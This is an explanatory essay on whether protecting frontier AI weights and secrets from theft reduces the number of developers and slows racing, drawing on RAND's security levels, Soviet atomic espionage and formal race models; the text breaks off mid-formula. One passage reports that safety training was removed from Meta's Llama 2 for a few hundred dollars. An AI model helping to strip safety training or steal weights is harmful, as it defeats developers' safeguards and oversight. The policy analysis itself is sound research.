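# Does protecting frontier AI from theft limit the number of developers, and does that slow the race?

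## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and why the number of developers matters

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that can train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training produces a large file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid for the training.

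Many people who work on AI policy therefore see protection against theft as a way to limit how many organisations hold the most capable models. Some also expect a smaller field to be safer because there would be less racing (developing faster, or with less care, than one would without rivals). Others suspect that strong protection could make the race worse.

### What a developer holds

Model weights are the numbers learned in training. RAND concentrated on them partly because they embody everything expensive about a model, and partly because a thief needs little else to use them. The thief needs enough chips to run the model, at a cost RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network before training, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

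Weights are also easier to defend because they can be kept on a few guarded servers. Most employees who use a model never need to read the weight file, so a developer can give them an interface that resists copying. The size of the file also slows theft. Frontier models run to terabytes, and copying a single terabyte at one megabyte per second takes nearly twelve days, which is why RAND's stricter benchmarks include hardware limits on outgoing data. But Lisa Thiergart, a researcher on AI security, said in the talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres.

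Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model better, and they are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND study, found them in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of the most valuable are very short. Experts at the team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. These secrets matter because better algorithms greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

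Stealing a frontier model's weights gives the thief that one working model immediately, but doesn't make them a frontier developer. A stolen training method has to be applied before it yields a model, which takes compute, data and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. A thief with those resources may become a frontier developer. Anyone counting "actors" therefore has to specify whether they mean everyone who holds a frontier model or only those who can develop one.

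Opinions differ on whether secrets or model weights matter more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the secrets were the more urgent problem, because developers were already working out the methods for the next generation of models. He argued that a stolen GPT-4 would do China little good without the secrets, and that having them was worth as much as having ten to a hundred times as much compute. He also thought they could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of a given breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

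A developer's other assets are its data, chips and staff. Much training data comes from the public web or from commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Nobody can copy a chip over a network. Staff can take jobs elsewhere and bring what they know with them. RAND also counts distillation among the routes of attack, which means training one model on the outputs of another without access to the second model's weights.

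Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so guarding particular copies of them gains nothing. A thief could remove the safety training from a stolen model. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how his group at the nonprofit Palisade Research did this to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also compares stolen models with open ones, and adds that a stolen closed model might come without any of the precautions that developers take before an open release.

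### RAND's five security levels

Weight security is the set of measures that stop outsiders and insiders from copying a model's weights. RAND grades it by how capable an attacker the system can withstand, on a scale companies and governments now commonly use. The figures for people, time and money are rough upper limits for a single attack.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Scale of the operation |
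|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
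| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Between level 3 and level 4, the attackers change from criminals to governments. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than a hundred level-4 operations a year but reserve level-5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND also claims less for level-5 security. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most of that attacker's attempts, while at level 5 it need only be plausible that the system can do so.

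The measures get more burdensome with each level. At level 2, the weights are stored only on servers. Level 3 adds tight control over who can access them and a programme against insider threats. Level 4 moves critical protections into hardware because software no longer counts as trustworthy. At level 5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for that level.

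Developers are well short of that. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most were between levels 2 and 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that put both companies at or just below level 3.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 of the 12 safety policies that companies had published included weight security. Google DeepMind's policy recommends stronger security for more capable models, with level 2 for a model that gives meaningful help towards weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of its research teams. The policy says that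 the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together. Such a condition makes sense because strong security is expensive. Ladish guessed that level 5 might cost a third of a developer's budget, and a company that paid it alone would fall behind the ones that did not.

### The case for security, and the weakest link

The argument that security restrains the race is that it keeps the number of actors with frontier models small. If nobody can steal the weights, anyone who wants a frontier model has to train one, and few can afford to. A smaller group can reach agreement more easily, and its least careful member is likely to be more careful than the least careful member of a larger group.

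A few developers can negotiate an agreement more easily than many can. Compliance is also easier to inspect if the models are secure against theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring inference, the running of a finished model, works only if inspectors can monitor every instance of it. It proposes confining the weights to a few sites, such as the data centre where the model was trained, under security that another party can check. A single stolen copy running elsewhere would defeat this arrangement.

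The point about care rests on weakest-link risk, which means that one failure harms everyone, so the danger depends on the least careful actor. Ladish expected thieves to be less careful than average, reasoning that someone under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow its maker's safety plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that a thief lacks the incentives that come from having a reputation, legal exposure and a customer base.

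Supporters also argue that theft could wipe out a developer's lead overnight, meaning the time it could lose before its nearest rival catches up. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make race dynamics worse. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argued from the same premise that America should not let the companies push the frontier at all until they can keep out state hackers.

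A short sum shows why numbers matter to the weakest link. Suppose that each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. One actor avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three actors and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten.

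The calculation assumes that the actors fail independently. If every developer relied on the same flawed safety method, they would tend to fail together, and in the extreme case the risk would stay at 5% however many there were. The calculation also assumes that *p* is the same for everyone and does not change with *n*. Allowing *p* to differ between actors is easy and strengthens Ladish's point. Adding a single thief at 30% to three developers at 5% brings the total to 40% again, as much as adding seven more developers at 5% would. The assumption that *p* does not change with *n* matters more, because dropping it can reverse the conclusion.

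A related problem, the unilateralist's curse, can arise even among careful, well-meaning agents when any one of them can take a step that affects them all (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Each judges the step with some error, and whoever overrates it most goes ahead. As a result, the group takes harmful steps too often, and larger groups do so more often.

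The same formula applies, again assuming independence, with *p* now the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent would make the mistake about 16% of the time, while the chance that at least one of four agents makes it is about a half. Agreements that need everyone to take part have the opposite problem, because any one party can block them by refusing. If each party had a 20% chance of refusing to sign a treaty, three parties would all sign about half the time and ten only about one time in nine. How far to trust the general lesson is debatable. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, notes that the paper's authors themselves admit history does not clearly favour holding back.

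### The opposing chain

The opposing argument also starts with theft being blocked. The leaders then keep their advantage, and rivals and the public see less of what they are doing. Winning becomes worth more because the winner can keep the prize, so every contender has more reason to race.

One worry is entrenchment, a lasting advantage for current leaders that newcomers cannot overcome on merit. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) considers it dangerous to concentrate frontier AI in a few organisations, whatever the character of the people in charge, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." On this view, a fall from ten developers to three would not be a gain, even if it lowered the weakest-link sum.

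Secrecy is a separate drawback. The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for protecting algorithmic secrets from states include limits on travel, reviews of staff publications and social media, and, at the highest level, living quarters on site. Staff under such rules will tell outsiders less about safety problems as well as training methods, although the same framework includes protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards. Rival governments would also learn less. Espionage gives a state a rough idea of how capable its rival's model is, and a state that cannot find this out may plan for the worst.

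The claim about incentives appears most plainly in a forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's weights, the winner does not stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less. Securing the weights therefore makes winning worth more. The post presents this as a plausible side effect and does not conclude that security is harmful on balance. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan considered the two extremes. If anyone could steal a model, only a philanthropist would pay to build one. If theft were impossible, the first to reach human-level AI could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan had doubts about this reasoning, and an obvious reason for doubt is that companies have invested heavily in models they could not protect from a capable state.

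On the opposing argument, *p* depends on how much there is to win. Suppose that better security cut the field from ten actors to three but made those three race harder. If each one's *p* rose from 5% to about 16%, the total risk would be back at 40%, so the smaller field is safer only if *p* stays below that 16%. Having fewer actors could also lower *p*, because a developer with fewer rivals close behind may feel able to slow down. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out which effect is stronger.

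Both chains take for granted that developers can block theft. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, gives the name "security doomers" to people who think that they cannot stop sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage disagrees with them, and considers weights in particular a good thing to protect. That is the first of several links on which evidence exists or might be found:

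- Weight security can stop a determined state. The record of breaches at AI companies bears on this, as does Soviet espionage against the American atomic bomb project.
- Blocking theft keeps the number of capable actors down. It would not if rivals could catch up through distillation, their own research or open-weight models.
- A smaller number of developers reaches agreements more easily, and keeps them.
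- Developers with fewer rivals take more care.
- A leader whose lead is safe from theft spends some of it on safety.
- Protection entrenches the leaders, whether they are companies or a single government-backed project.
- Secrecy hides dangerous conduct from the public, and leads rivals to race harder out of fear.
- A prize that nobody can steal draws more money and haste into the race.

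## Soviet atomic espionage and the early nuclear arms race

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. Soviet designers copied the American plutonium bomb from descriptions that spies took from Los Alamos, the secret weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Many American and Soviet records are now open, so historians can estimate how much time the theft saved and ask what the Americans would have done with a longer lead.

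### What the spies took, and how Kurchatov used it

The Manhattan Project, which some people now want to repeat for AI, pursued two explosive materials. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that is expensive to separate from the common form. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of metal into another. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often for this design, and would set off the chain reaction before the pieces came together. Los Alamos solved the problem with implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once.

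Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, worked on both routes. In New York in 1944 he helped develop gaseous diffusion, the separation process the Americans came to rely on. From August 1944 to June 1946 he worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that he had sent the Soviets extensive written data on both. He gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test.

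David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, worked on moulds for the shaped explosives. He handed over sketches of this work, a diagram of the bomb and a list of colleagues who might agree to spy. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, supplied a second account of implosion and information on separating uranium. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design was not an American trick.

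The congressional study does not list Hall among the spies. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Why spy?* (2015) that Hall used a different courier from the other two, and that the FBI never had enough evidence for a clean case against him. Wellerstein also notes that the project's security staff listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, first saw stolen reports in late 1942 and could show them to almost nobody. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises the work of the historian David Holloway, Kurchatov passed on their contents by proposing promising lines of research and dropping ideas into seminars, and his colleagues admired his intuition. He also drew up requests for technical information, according to an account published by the Wilson Center.

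Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, feared that the reports were disinformation. So Kurchatov's deputy Yulii Khariton and his group had to check Fuchs's description independently, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995. They still chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Kurchatov's team started an experimental reactor in December 1946 and a production reactor in June 1948. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway said that Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. The first Soviet test came about two years later than planned, but still early enough to shock Washington.

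### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years, since it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. He put the saving no higher because Soviet physics was already strong. In 1941 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had used published work by Peierls, and no secrets, to calculate that about ten kilograms of explosive material would be enough for a bomb.

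American officials arrived at slightly lower figures soon after Fuchs's arrest. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a magazine in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The congressional study estimated that all the known spies together had sped it up by 18 months or more. Its staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least that much further along if it had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. The Americans had built three uranium separation plants, each using a different process, and only gaseous diffusion, which Fuchs had told the Soviets about, proved worth keeping.

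That is a good reason to think the spies helped the Soviet programme as a whole, but it can't explain the date of the first test. The 1949 bomb used plutonium, and the Soviets produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Fuchs's information about plutonium explains the date better. The Soviets had no plutonium samples to measure. Without him, they would have had to make some before they could discover its spontaneous fission and see that they needed implosion. With his help, they could work on the reactor and the implosion design at the same time.

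Wellerstein thinks the time saved by espionage is very hard to estimate, because Soviet scientists independently redid all the work. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), left open whether the spies had saved any time, though he thought they had certainly reduced uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from these events, argues in response that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, and about two years is a reasonable guess for the time saved, but nobody has derived that figure from a detailed model of the Soviet programme.

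### Uranium, labour and a published report

In August 1945 the Soviet government had a bomb design but did not know where it would find the uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to buy up or seize the world's supply, and claimed that December to control about 90% of known uranium and thorium. Like compute in AI, uranium was a scarce physical input that a thief still had to obtain after stealing the ideas.

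In some respects, the uranium shortage gave the Soviets more trouble than the physics did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that the find saved a year in building the experimental reactor, a large share of the time Holloway credits the whole espionage effort with saving. Soviet prospectors then found large deposits in eastern Germany in 1946. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. It used prison labour in some of the mines and on the building that housed the production reactor.

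Espionage also made Groves's control of uranium less effective. A reactor could make plutonium from uranium that the Soviets would have struggled to enrich, and the stolen design showed them how to use the plutonium in a bomb. Controls on both materials and information would have delayed the Soviets longer than either could alone.

The American government published some of the information itself. On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. Officials thought that a democratic public should know about the bomb, and that a single approved text would prevent leaks by showing former staff what they could discuss. Gordin found that the Soviets used the report as a guide to separation methods, a checklist of problems, and a textbook for thousands of engineers. Its use as a textbook may have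 mattered a good deal, since Kurchatov couldn't give those engineers the stolen papers.

Some American scientists argued in the late 1940s that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed it. Wellerstein contrasts this with the view of the better-informed generals, who expected secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. Nobody who understood the physics expected secrecy to keep the United States the only nuclear power. By the generals' standard, the secrecy that remained despite Soviet espionage probably did some good, and better secrecy would have done more.

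### What the Americans did with their monopoly

If Holloway's estimate is right, the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years without the spies. Supporters of security would hope that a leader would use that time to reach an agreement.

The United States made its main attempt at international control of atomic energy on 14 June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed compulsory inspections and penalties that no country could veto. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for his proposals on 31 December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council. The U.S. Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947, more than two years before the Soviet test. The talks therefore failed while the United States still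 had its monopoly, so the loss of that monopoly to spying was not the cause. A few more years would have helped only if one side had changed its mind.

Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviets couldn't build their own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. In November 1946, Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his correspondence with Molotov, points out that he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and stood to gain from looking reasonable while it continued. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Holloway's book reaches the same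 conclusion, and holds that Stalin would have refused even if Baruch had left the veto in place.

The Americans also had no clear plan for using their monopoly to win concessions, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's summary of Holloway's work. They had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Stalin had decided to show that the bomb did not frighten him, to deny them any diplomatic advantage from it.

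This complicates the claim that fewer actors make agreement easier. A state with a monopoly can bargain only with states that don't yet have the technology, and they may see any agreement as a way of keeping them behind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when both had large arsenals.

Two more years without a Soviet bomb might still have delayed or prevented the Korean War. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, and agreed in 1950 partly because he thought his own bomb would deter it. But Stalin had other reasons to change his mind, including the communist victory in China in 1949, so it is hard to judge how much the bomb influenced his decision.

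### Bohr's proposal for openness

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted the Americans and British to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and to treat it as a danger to everyone. A committee advising Truman also came to favor telling Stalin. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Stalin already knew about the American bomb project from his spies, but he did not hurry to build his own bomb until after Hiroshima. A British report that judged the bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it at first. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more staff. Stalin ordered the crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. American secrecy about the project therefore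 can't have prompted him to race. He reacted to the use of the bomb, and a private warning beforehand would not have changed what he saw it do.

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he agreed with Bohr when he began his book but disagreed by the time he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Truman said, and might have taken a frank statement as a threat. He still thinks Truman should have spoken frankly, because doing so could have reduced the distrust that followed.

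The American project is better evidence that ignorance of a rival can start a race. Roosevelt gave the bomb top priority because he feared Hitler was building one, but Germany had decided against a full effort. Bohr's proposal would not have corrected that ignorance, but a good spy in Berlin might have, by reporting what the Germans were doing.

### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

American secrecy also helped create another nuclear power. Brown records that Britain was the first state to decide to build a bomb, in 1941. It then merged its work into the Manhattan Project. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

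The Act was not the only reason Britain built its own bomb. The UK government's *The decision to build a British atomic bomb* (2022) describes Attlee as convinced that the bomb had changed warfare, and quotes Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, as wanting the Union Jack on it. Britain might have built its own weapon even if the Americans had kept sharing information. But the Act took away the main alternative, a joint programme, and Britain had enough experience to build a bomb alone.

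The dates also suggest a limit to how much knowledge can speed up a bomb program. British scientists had worked inside the Manhattan Project, but Britain still took almost six years from Attlee's decision to its first test. The Soviet Union had stolen papers and made a far larger effort, and it took four years from Stalin's order.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction, and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would work on one. The Soviet test and the exposure of Fuchs both came shortly before, and writers often treat them as a single shock.

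The American campaign for the hydrogen bomb began with the first Soviet atomic test. Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949, and on 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged a "quantum jump" to stay ahead. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed the proposal. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that by 19 January 1950 Truman had accepted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's argument that it would be intolerable for the Soviets alone to have such a bomb. At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they nodded, he said there was no choice.

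Fuchs signed his confession on 27 January, eight days after Truman had made up his mind. Accounts differ on whether the news influenced the decision. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, Truman's advisers discussed Fuchs on 31 January, while Oxford University Press (2013) reports that Truman heard of the confession some days earlier. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), considers that the news came too late to matter. A declassified memorandum from AFSA (1950), the American codebreaking agency, shows that British and American investigators had identified Fuchs by August 1949, so some officials may have known about him during the debate. But the Soviet test and the Joint Chiefs' argument are enough to explain Truman's choice.

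In March 1950 Truman secretly issued a second order, for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) write in *The H-Bomb* that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this order. Supporters of the bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued that Fuchs might have given the Soviets a head start.

Fuchs had not given the Soviets a workable hydrogen bomb, so the exposure of his spying made the Americans race harder against a head start that didn't exist. The design he knew about, from a conference in 1946, was wrong on every important point, as the physicist Hans Bethe explained in a secret history in 1952. The Americans discovered this within months of Truman's decision to develop the bomb, but Soviet scientists kept working on a version of the design until early 1954. Fuchs had also passed on one idea that later proved central, the use of radiation to compress the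 fuel, but neither side understood its significance at the time.

The Soviets reacted to the Americans in turn. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the coming atomic test and had not acted on this. Within days of Truman's public announcement of the American hydrogen bomb decision, Beria was asking for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them in late February 1950. Holloway's evidence suggests that the American decision, or at least the publicity about it, determined when the Soviets went ahead. Earlier, in 1982, Bundy had assumed that they went ahead without hesitation, at about the same time as the Americans or before them.

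Secrecy made it harder for the Americans to consider not developing the hydrogen bomb. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, didn't know how many atomic bombs his country had. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two members of Oppenheimer's advisory committee, suggested that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop a hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. Bundy found no sign that anyone had asked them to elaborate or had proposed a test ban to Truman. The United States never proposed the pledge to the Soviets, who might well have refused it.

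A state that can't see its rival's progress may plan for the worst, and a commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* thinks it would then spend as little as it could on safety. The Americans had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953, and assumed it was going as fast as possible. According to Bundy, the physicist Herbert York later calculated that the Americans could have waited for that test and still kept up. But Bundy adds that a president who held back would have suffered heavy political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to break through.

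The hydrogen bomb is also a rough test of how far a rival can get without a stolen design. The United States exploded its first one in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a bomb on the same principle three years later. Holloway reports that later Russian evidence shows Soviet scientists learned nothing of interest from the fallout of the American test, though Hirsch and Mathews had suspected that they worked out the secret from it. In November 1955 the scientists were still telling their leaders that they didn't know whether the Americans had found the same principle. The gap was a year shorter than it had been with the atomic bomb, when spies had given the Soviets the design, though by then they also had the advantage of an established nuclear industry.

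### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The spies stole a design, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium, and Wellerstein points out that producing the explosive material is most of the work of building a bomb. Stolen model weights are a finished product, so the nearest equivalent in 1945 would have been a machine for duplicating American bombs. The two or three years that Holloway says espionage saved the Soviets are therefore a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets, which also take industry and skill to use, than to the theft of weights.

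How much stolen secrets help a rival depends heavily on what kind of knowledge puts the leader ahead. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that spies will matter most if progress comes from a few abstract ideas that are easy to pass on, and less if it comes mainly from building larger systems. It also suggests that spies probably can't steal research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. AI spies may also differ from atomic spies in their motives and the risks they face. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from ideology and risked prison or death, while an employee of a private company may want money and face a smaller penalty.

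Nuclear weapons also threatened people chiefly through deliberate use. The fear about an AI race is that a hurried developer will lose control of its own system. The early nuclear race offers much less evidence about that kind of carelessness, but there is some. Before the Soviet test of August 1953, the organisers realised that fallout might spread over a wide area and moved large numbers of people away from the area at the last minute.

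## Models of AI races with few and many competitors

The nuclear race of the 1940s had two main contestants, so it can't show how the danger would have changed with five. In a formal model, researchers can vary the number of competitors and hold everything else constant. A model can also improve on the weakest-link calculation, which gave every developer a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe. In a race model, each developer chooses how careful to be based on what its rivals are likely to do, and the chance of catastrophe depends on those choices. The results depend entirely on the assumptions and are not forecasts.

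### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model of an AI race that much later work cites. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a weaker team can easily overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

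A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, so both keep cutting until neither would gain from cutting further.

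To find that point, suppose all the teams are at safety *s* and one makes a further small cut, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team loses *e* when the success belongs to someone else. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway and its AI is now ε more likely to fail. Gain and cost balance at

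*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the fraction is 1 or more. For the two teams above, *s* is 0.5. The probability of disaster is 50%, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would have had if both had stayed safe.

With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. Only the winner builds an AI in this model, and each of the five teams will probably lose, so a team risks less by cutting safety than it would with fewer competitors. The cut still improves its chances of winning by as much as before. All the extra danger therefore comes from how the teams behave, whereas in the weakest-link calculation it came from the number of teams.

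### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster at *e* = 1:

| Teams | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
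| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because at that level the second team has no reason to cut safety to catch up. Two capabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the average safety level is a third and the probability of disaster is 67%. Among five teams, the top two are only a sixth apart on average.

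Teams that know nothing are always the safest, because a leader that can see a rival close behind gives up nearly all its safety, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. This supports secrecy less than it seems to, since better security would hide a developer's capability from its rivals but not from the developer itself. The relevant comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge, shown in the last two columns. Safety is the same in both at μ = 1, and differs by about eight percentage points for two teams at μ = 2. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

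More teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, the winner among many teams is nearly always a strong one that doesn't need to take risks. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

This model does not include theft, but the formula Δ/*e* suggests how theft would affect safety when capabilities are public. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rival stole enough to cut that lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.1. This is a simple version of the argument that a leader needs a secure lead before it can risk being careful.

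### The prize and the shared danger

The teams in that model choose only once, and then the race ends. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) studied how fast developers would go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later model less dangerous. A developer that goes slowly therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also stays at that level for longer.

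Gan compares racing with a common rule that binds every developer to the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff. Two forces make developers go faster when they race than they would under this rule.

Gan's model includes a prize for commercial leadership. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Someone wins the prize however fast the developers go, so as a group they gain nothing from competing for it.

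Gan calls the other force the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them, but each developer considers only its own loss. With three developers, each takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds.

Gan combines the two by asking how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, it need only exceed the discount rate *r*, which is the cost of waiting and which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing developer, one of *N*, demands

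*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

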